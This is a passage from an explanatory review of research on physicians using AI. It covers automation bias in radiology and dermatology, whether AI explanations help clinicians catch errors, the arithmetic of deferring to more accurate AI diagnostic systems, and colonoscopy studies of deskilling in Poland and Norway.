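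In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the shape of the vessels as an aneurysm. The table below compares the two experiments.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Aneurysm-free scans called normal: no AI | Aneurysm-free scans called normal: false AI mark |
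|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead. Among the most experienced, the false marks did not change how often readers called a brain scan normal, but accuracy on mammograms was almost 37 percentage points lower when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

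The difference between the tasks may be part of the explanation. Neighbouring grades on a suspicion scale have no sharp boundary, so a radiologist can move from one to the next without feeling that she has contradicted herself. Calling a normal vessel an aneurysm is a bigger step. The mammography experiment also opened with a run of correct suggestions, which may have made the readers less careful. Both experiments were small, and each percentage in the brain-scan columns is based on just 30 readings of aneurysm-free scans.

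A much larger study of skin diagnosis also suggests that experience helps physicians resist wrong AI advice. Orson Xu, of Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), and his colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI describes them in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. When the AI was wrong but gave a convincing explanation, the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often than the physicians did.

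Xu's explanation is that experts can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know. Beginners have little to check it against, so they treat the reasoning itself as part of the evidence. For example, a physician who has seen hundreds of cases of psoriasis will notice if an AI system describes the scaling correctly but puts it on the wrong part of the body. A student may know only that psoriasis causes scaling, so the description will seem to fit.

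Experience only partly protected physicians from following wrong AI advice. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation from an LLM. The Lahore physicians could read ChatGPT's recommendation before thinking about the case, but those in the CORA study had to commit to their own view first, which may have made them look more independent than they are in daily work.

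### Explanations often fail to help

An obvious remedy is to have the AI give its reasons, so that physicians can spot the bad ones. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, their diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

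Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that a standard AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also showed which parts of the chest X-ray its answer was based on. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area the model relied on, but a physician who doesn't know how such models go wrong may mistake a patch in an odd place for a subtle finding.

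LLMs can give explanations in words, which ought to be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw the output of OpenAI's GPT-4, including the mistakes it made, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

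The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with physicians working alone. The other two formats produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the LLM's errors.

Their figures on wrong answers only partly support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation did so in 25% to 31%, depending on whether the accompanying text was otherwise accurate. So step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have made wrong answers easier to reject. It may have helped in other ways, since GPT-4 was itself right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), and the radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its right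 answers. The advantage remained, though, when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct.

Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did worst, matching GPT-4's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. This is surprising because doctors learn to draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. However, GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format, so the list group may have seen errors that were more convincing.

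Misleading AI explanations can leave medical students less accurate than no explanation at all. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to answer questions with no explanation, with correct AI explanations, or with misleading ones written to sound plausible. The students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. In a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) writes that students scored 21% on the 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misled group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted.

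Correct and misleading explanations also both made students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. The misled students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have used their confidence to judge when to ask for help.

Teng and colleagues conclude that for beginners the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones, but the scores leave some doubt about this. Exam questions of this kind usually have about five options, so blind guessing would score about 20%, almost the same as the group without explanations. That group's errors also look like guesses, since a quarter of them fell on the option that the misleading explanations supported, as chance would produce with four wrong options. The students therefore had very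 little judgement of their own on these questions for AI to displace.

The small benefit from correct explanations is also odd. When explanations were misleading, students chose the promoted option in about 64% of all answers (70% of the 91% that were wrong). If students had followed correct explanations as readily, they would have scored far more than 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations gave the medical facts without pointing as clearly to one option. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* adds that the students took an artificial test without supervision, whereas trainees on a ward have senior colleagues who can question their reasoning.

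### From a wrong answer to displaced judgement

The registered protocol of the Lahore trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives measuring automation bias as its aim. The trial compared physicians who had good AI advice with physicians who had some bad advice, and nobody worked without AI. Lower accuracy in the group with some bad advice would therefore not be enough to show that AI had displaced the physicians' judgement.

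Suppose 60 of 100 physicians would diagnose a difficult case correctly on their own. Correct advice helps another 30, so 90 get it right. With wrong advice, only the original 60 get it right, because they ignore the advice. The results differ by 30 points even though no physician has given up a right answer. The Lahore estimate of 62% for the flawed cases would fit this pattern if the physicians would have scored about 62% alone. If they would have scored 85% alone, the bad advice led them to give up many right answers. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

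The same problem affects studies that count every match with a wrong AI answer as automation bias, because the count includes mistakes physicians would have made alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used this rule in a simulation where trainees read breast images. The figures from Spitzer and colleagues have the same weakness, because their radiologists gave no answer before seeing the AI's.

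Jabbour and colleagues provide stronger evidence of harm because they also tested clinicians without AI. Clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate with the biased model than on their own. The CORA study's evidence is even more direct, because it identifies 17 decisions in which a physician had the right answer, saw a wrong one from the AI and switched to it.

Even those 17 decisions may not all have been deference. The physicians had just read the cited passages and judged whether they supported the answer. Some may have weighed the evidence carefully and got it wrong. Others may have glanced at a passage, seen the name of the right disease and deferred. The study recorded the same switch in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by asking physicians to explain each change of answer, or by showing them the case again a week later without CORA's answer to see whether they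 still believed it.

There is firmer evidence that physicians do not always follow the AI's advice. In the CORA study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues gave a different diagnosis at least about 70% of the time in two of the three formats. This is still weak protection for patients, since the CORA physicians gave up about a third of their right answers after wrong advice. Sánchez's review, which covers the mammography and Lahore experiments, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

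Whether physicians fail to check AI advice or check it and are still misled also affects which remedy would help. A warning may help a physician who accepts an answer without reading it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of such warnings by the Lahore group. A physician who reads the source but misjudges it has already done the checking that a warning is meant to prompt. She would gain more from an AI system that marks the exact sentence its answer depends on, or indicates that it found none.

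## Do physicians add anything to the AI's own answer?

A physician working with AI can be more accurate than she would be alone but still less accurate than the AI alone. Her patients would then do better if she accepted every answer it gave. Emanuel and his co-authors expect this to become normal as AI improves, because physicians will reject more good advice than bad. Their prediction is easy to check in any experiment that recorded physicians' opinions before and after they saw the AI's answer.

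### The arithmetic of deference

Start with the cases in which either the physician or the AI is right, but not both. Let x be the number in which the physician is wrong and the AI right, and y the number in which the physician is right and the AI wrong. A physician who always accepts the AI's answer gets all of the x cases right and all of the y cases wrong. If she uses her judgement instead, she gets x × uptake of the first group right and y × resistance of the second. Her judgement therefore beats full deference only if

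x × uptake + y × resistance > x

which is the same as

y × resistance > x × (1 − uptake).

The left side is the number of AI mistakes she catches, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers she rejects. The invented physician who read 40 cases caught four mistakes and rejected three correct answers, so she got one more case right than the colleague who adopted all of the AI's answers.

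The physicians in the CORA study did not do as well. The table compares their results with what they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave, calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right if physicians had always accepted CORA's answer | Right in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 0 | 31 |
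| Only CORA | 171 | 171 | 110 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 644 (87.5%) | 608 (82.6%) |

The physicians caught 31 of CORA's mistakes but rejected 61 of its right answers. They also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with, which the formula doesn't count. CORA raised their accuracy well above the 70.8% they scored alone, but they would have scored almost five points higher if they had accepted all its answers.

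Greater scepticism would not have brought the physicians up to CORA's own accuracy, because they turned down 61 of its right answers and it made only 48 mistakes for them to catch. At the rate they actually caught mistakes, they needed to accept about 82% of its right answers to match it, but they accepted 64%.

The citations weren't a good guide to when the physicians should override CORA either. If they had accepted its answer whenever a cited passage seemed to support it and otherwise kept their own, they would have scored 84.1%. That is better than their actual score but worse than always accepting CORA's answer, because CORA was right more often than they were when they disagreed, even when no passage seemed to support its answer.

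The comparison favors CORA in one respect, because the researchers drew their questions only from the 45.5% of a larger collection for which CORA's search system rated the relevant material it found as sufficient. Dermatologists cannot limit their practice to such questions, and CORA may be wrong more often on the others. On the other hand, CORA used Llama 4 Scout, an LLM that a clinic can run on its own computers. With the stronger GPT-5, the same system answered 93% of the larger question set correctly, which would leave physicians fewer mistakes to catch.

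The totals also treat every error as equally serious. The physicians would reduce harm overall if catching one of CORA's mistakes prevented a little over twice as much harm as rejecting a correct answer caused, but the published counts don't show how serious each error was.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues described experiments in which radiologists also gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the image. The radiologists treated the two as independent opinions, although the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both a radiologist and an AI. Access to the AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, while information about the patient's history did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case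 to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

### Turning weak advice into a better plan

Full deference to the AI is a bad policy when the AI is weaker than the physician. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so far that organs fail. Physicians have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

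The AI system in the study compared each patient with 100 similar patients from hospital records and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The researchers first tested it on the records of 6,928 other patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. This advantage disappeared for complex patients, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems, and these are the patients doctors are most likely to want help with.

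The researchers then recruited 228 US critical care physicians for an experiment with six complex cases based on real patients. Each physician treated four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 possible plans for each. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and the plans with the highest rating counted as optimal. Each physician saw AI advice on all but one case, which showed how they did unaided. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw treatments to avoid.

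| AI advice | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed it | Optimal decisions in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation did almost 25 percentage points better than if they had always followed it, so they clearly added something to the AI's answer. They also did nine points better than unaided physicians, but it is less certain that the AI helped them, because after statistical adjustment the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077).

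Sivaraman and colleagues explain the result by "advice adaptation", in which a physician changes the AI's plan instead of accepting or rejecting it. The plans formed a grid, with amounts of fluid along one side and uses of vasopressors along the other, so a physician could agree with the AI about fluid and disagree about vasopressors.

When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a plan next to it on the grid in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. When the recommendation was good, they did so in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% without advice. The increase under poor advice could have been chance, but the contrast between good and poor advice was too large to be chance. Under poor advice, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

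One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, whose blood pressure had dropped to 71/53. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to make the vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid. The AI could not have suggested this plan, because none of the twelve treatments it could recommend was conditional.

A physician whose first idea is wrong may see a wrong recommendation, reconsider and arrive at a third plan that is right. Uptake and resistance don't capture this contribution, because both assume that she ends up with either her own first answer or the AI's. To include it, the left side of the formula needs another term, equal to the number of cases in which both are wrong multiplied by the share of those cases in which the physician ends up right. In the CORA study this term was zero, because nobody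 reached the right answer in the 44 decisions where both were wrong. Many treatment decisions allow a physician to accept part of a recommendation, which multiple-choice questions rarely do.

Some physicians in the sepsis experiment may have deferred to the AI. Those shown its recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

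There is also little evidence on why physicians adapted the advice. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again. One of them felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If the AI helped by prompting physicians to reconsider, a random recommendation might have helped nearly as much. The study could have tested this with a group that saw random recommendations.

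Physicians also had information that the AI did not. The written cases included findings from physical examinations and scans, while the AI worked from measurements, medications and other structured records. This extra information, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, may explain part of the physicians' lead.

The AI's score also depends on which six cases the researchers picked. Each recommendation is either optimal for a patient or not, so a score of 31.8% means the AI was right in roughly two of the six cases. Someone on Meehl's side could also object that the experiment marked physicians by how far they agreed with other physicians, whereas the AI looked for the treatment with the fewest deaths. But death rates in hospital records can mislead too, because doctors tend to give vasopressors to sicker patients, which can make the drugs look more dangerous than they are. Sivaraman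 and colleagues accept that both expert ratings and estimates from past records are imperfect substitutes for knowing whether a patient would have survived.

The sepsis and CORA results are compatible. Unaided physicians were about 15 points ahead of the sepsis AI, and CORA was about 17 points ahead of unaided physicians. Always accepting the AI's answer would have made physicians less accurate in the first study and more accurate in the second. A hospital deciding how much its doctors should defer to an AI therefore needs to know whether the doctors or the AI would be more accurate on each kind of case. An average over all patients can hide this, as it did with the sepsis system.

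### AI alone against physicians

LLMs have outperformed generalist physicians on written diagnostic cases for some time. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). All could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the answers in much the same way as in the Lahore trial.

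Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although the sample was small and the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scores don't show whether physicians with access to GPT-4 gained so little because they rejected its right answers or because they failed to ask it useful questions.

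GPT-4 is now old, and later trials had more encouraging results for physicians who use AI. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than physicians without it, but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. But neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone. The paper also cites reviews in which physicians with an LLM did better on average than unaided physicians on several diagnostic measures, though results differed widely between studies.

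In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system is tested. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A separate AI system holds the patient's file and reveals only what the physician or AI asks for. If a requested test is not in the file, this separate system makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case. MAI-DxO has one LLM play five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, for example, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

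The *Science* study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, while generalist physicians working alone with reference materials diagnosed 36%, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. On a set of emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*.

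MAI-DxO's lead on the difficult cases is so large that physicians would struggle to improve on it by choosing between its answer and their own. In the best case, they would be right in all of the 17% of cases that it got wrong, and would never give up a right answer for its wrong one. They would still have to accept almost three-quarters of its right answers in the remaining disagreements just to match it (1 − 17/64 = 73%). The physicians in the CORA study accepted 64%. In practice, physicians and AI will both fail on some of the same hard cases, so physicians would have to accept even more.

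The comparison on the journal cases was somewhat unfair to physicians. UA.News notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases like these, and that the study included neither. A general practitioner who sees a patient with a rare blood disease would normally refer them. That also takes judgement, but a test that requires a final diagnosis gives no credit for it.

Including specialists might narrow the gap, but the result does not depend on Microsoft's team of simulated doctors. GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt scored 78.9% on the same kind of case. Using the simulated team raised the score by about four points and cut the estimated cost of each case by about $3,000.

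The emergency cases are closer to ordinary hospital work, but the diagnoses used to mark the answers are less reliable. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed cases contain errors at a similar rate, some answers marked wrong were right. These errors could lower either side's score, so they make the comparison less certain but don't show that the AI's lead is false.

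A Harvard-led team reported in *Science* in April 2026 that AI had again outperformed physicians. The team tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, in several experiments, including one on real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the team graded the model's diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to hospital admission. The model's diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The emergency experiment covered 76 cases, so the gap is about nine patients.

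This study used real hospital records with all their gaps, and the AI's lead was much smaller than in Microsoft's simulation. The physicians, the models and the scoring also differed, so the records may not explain the smaller lead. The medical information service epocrates recommends, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as care unfolds. That advice is reasonable, but a physician who disagrees with a second opinion, whether from an AI or a colleague, still has to decide what to do. Both *Science* comparisons tested physicians against AI, so they do not show how well physicians would do if they could consult it.

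### What a test with a known answer leaves out

As the medical associations argue, physicians do much more than diagnose. These tests measure little of how physicians get information from patients, learn what patients want and take responsibility for the result.

Gathering information is the part of a physician's work that researchers have come closest to testing. MAI-DxO did not start with a complete case, so it had to decide what to ask. But it received every answer promptly and in clinical language from the patient's file. A real patient may forget which pills she takes, play down her drinking, or mention her chest pain only as she gets up to leave. The physician may also notice her wince as she sits down and ask about something neither of them had planned to discuss. The simulation cannot show how often such observations change a diagnosis.

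An AI system could do well on Microsoft's emergency set and still order far too many scans for other patients, because the set contained people whom the hospital had admitted, with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Many people who come to an emergency department are frightened or in pain but have nothing serious, and part of a physician's skill is sending them home without a string of tests.

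LLMs may be weaker early in a case. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which LLMs were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. A physician uses that list to decide what to ask or test next, so she might contribute most before the answer is clear. However, epocrates says AI may be especially useful for second opinions early in care, when information is limited. The disagreement may come from differences in the models or in how each study marked incomplete lists.

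The AI also did not take patients' wishes into account. One of the sepsis cases was a 51-year-old man with pancreatic cancer that had spread to his liver. He did not want resuscitation, but otherwise he wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home and spend time with his family. The AI ranked his treatments by the risk of dying in hospital, and its inputs included nothing about these goals. Three physicians in the experiment said they wanted the AI to consider goals other than survival.

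Decisions like this may have no correct answer. Bokov and colleagues note that second opinions can change a patient's treatment more often than they change the diagnosis, and that it isn't always possible to tell which opinion was more accurate. The deference calculation requires a definition of a right answer, and in this man's case that definition depends partly on what he wants.

These points show that patients need physicians, but not that physicians should override an AI system that is better at diagnosis. A dermatologist can accept the AI's judgement that a mole is a melanoma and then discuss with a frail 90-year-old whether he wants surgery. She defers to the AI on the factual question and uses her own judgement about what to do. Being responsible for the patient is also a reason to defer. A physician who will be held responsible for a missed melanoma has a strong reason to accept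 the more accurate diagnosis, unless she has information about the patient that the AI lacks.

In practice, the two questions are hard to separate. A recommendation to operate includes an assumption about how much risk the patient should accept, and a physician who takes the recommendation as fact may never ask the patient. The sepsis system, for example, presented its recommendation as the plan with the lowest risk of death. That sounds like a fact, but it treats survival as the only goal.

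Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to test MAI-DxO with patients who agree to talk to it alongside their usual care. UA.News reports that researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. The test should show how well it gathers information from people who are ill, worried and perhaps bad at describing their symptoms. To find out whether physicians add anything, the researchers would also need to show physicians the AI's recommendations and record their decisions before and after.

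## Do doctors lose skill by working with AI?

A physician can catch an AI's mistakes only if she can still do the task herself. Most studies of whether doctors keep that ability are of colonoscopy, and their results conflict. In Poland, experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI after using it for a few months. In a larger Norwegian trial, doctors did about as well after using AI as before. There is very little evidence on diagnostic reasoning.

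Fear of deskilling is much more common than proof of it. Most physicians in the survey of US health workers mentioned earlier said they feared it. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* reports interviews in which everyone involved in delivering the technology raised the same risk, and nobody discussed whether AI might improve clinicians' skills. Surveys and interviews can't show whether doctors' skills have declined, because a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't know she missed it.

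### Why colonoscopy became the test case

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths on its lining, called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so finding and removing them prevents disease. AI systems analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. A hospital can also switch the AI off for a day and count what the same doctors find without it. Few other medical tasks have both a measure linked to patients' health and an easy way to remove the AI.

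### The fall in Poland

Four Polish centres installed AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a randomised trial. After that, the AI ran automatically on some days and was off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, while doctors were getting used to the system.

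The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

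Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

The published counts suggest that the decline was uneven. Adenoma detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at two centres, but by only 3.8 and 0.8 points at the others. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. If everyone had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about 26 of those. Results for such small groups can vary a lot by chance.

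The two centres with the largest falls also started with the highest rates. A centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the decline at those two centres. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the two weaker centres should then have improved, but they got slightly worse.

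### What else changed that winter

All the doctors began using AI at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group that never used it. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could therefore have lowered the detection rate.

The biggest change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on the waiting list for diagnostic examinations, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients in the second period were also younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more often male, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025)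 concludes that differences between the patients probably still affect the result.

Doctors may also have been more tired or rushed. Diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this workload could have lowered detection. However, the count excludes the screening examinations that doctors had stopped doing, so their total workload may have risen much less. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

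The examinations done with AI give another reason to suspect that the patient mix changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the Polish patients had been equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the AI-assisted rate would probably have been above 28.4%.

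Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that doctors in earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, which would have made AI look more useful than it was. Their own data would fit that pattern, since 25.3% is an improvement on 22.4% but not on 28.4%. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors who worked without AI had used it before, which someone would have to check for each trial.

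Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors seem more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They also kept practising, since they still did almost half of their diagnostic examinations without AI. But a doctor who is used to seeing boxes around polyps may search less actively when the boxes are switched off. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. This habit would still count as deskilling, since doctors do worse without the AI, but they might recover quickly once they stopped expecting its help.

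In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were reallocating their skills. With AI watching for polyps, a doctor might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The study measured neither activity, so there is no evidence that doctors gained anything in exchange for the lower detection rate. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

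### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They each aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase, and together did 5,013. Seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial and were classed as inexperienced, while the other six had done more.

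The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
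| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they seem to have kept little of the gain afterwards. Their average rate stayed up by more than half of the gain, but this is misleading because the doctors with higher initial rates did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 299 examinations in the first phase and only 56 in the last. If every doctor had returned exactly to their initial rate, the group's average would still have risen to about 35.8%. The odds ratio, which accounts for which doctor did each examination, shows almost no change between the first and last phases.

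The experienced doctors' average rate hardly changed from phase to phase. Three of the six had a lower rate after AI than before, and three had a higher rate.

This is fairly good evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. The lower end of the confidence interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a bigger drop is unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of five points, so a fall of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

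The experienced doctors may also have relied little on the AI, which did not improve their detection even when it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it effectively, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who pays little attention to an AI system is unlikely to become dependent on it, so the trial is weaker evidence about doctors who rely on AI heavily.

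The inexperienced doctors' result is hard to interpret because an average of 17 months passed between the first phase and the last. Without AI, they might have improved in that time, so an unchanged result could mean that using AI kept them from improving. But they might not have improved much anyway, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group without AI would have helped to settle this.

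### How far the two studies conflict

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, including 6 experienced |
| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Timing of the later test without AI | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| Average number of AI-assisted examinations per doctor | About 39 | About 134 |
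| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included, 13% of the total |
| Examinations without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |

Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors could lose skill while they are still using AI and regain it after they stop, which would fit a change of habit. But if a hospital's AI fails one morning, its doctors are in a similar position to those in the Polish study, because they have just been using AI and expect it back soon. The Norwegian result would therefore offer little reassurance about the care of patients examined that day.

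The Norwegian doctors each did more than three times as many AI-assisted examinations as the Polish doctors, although the Polish figure leaves out screening and the first weeks after installation. If doctors steadily lost skill with every AI-assisted examination, the loss should have been easier to see in Norway.

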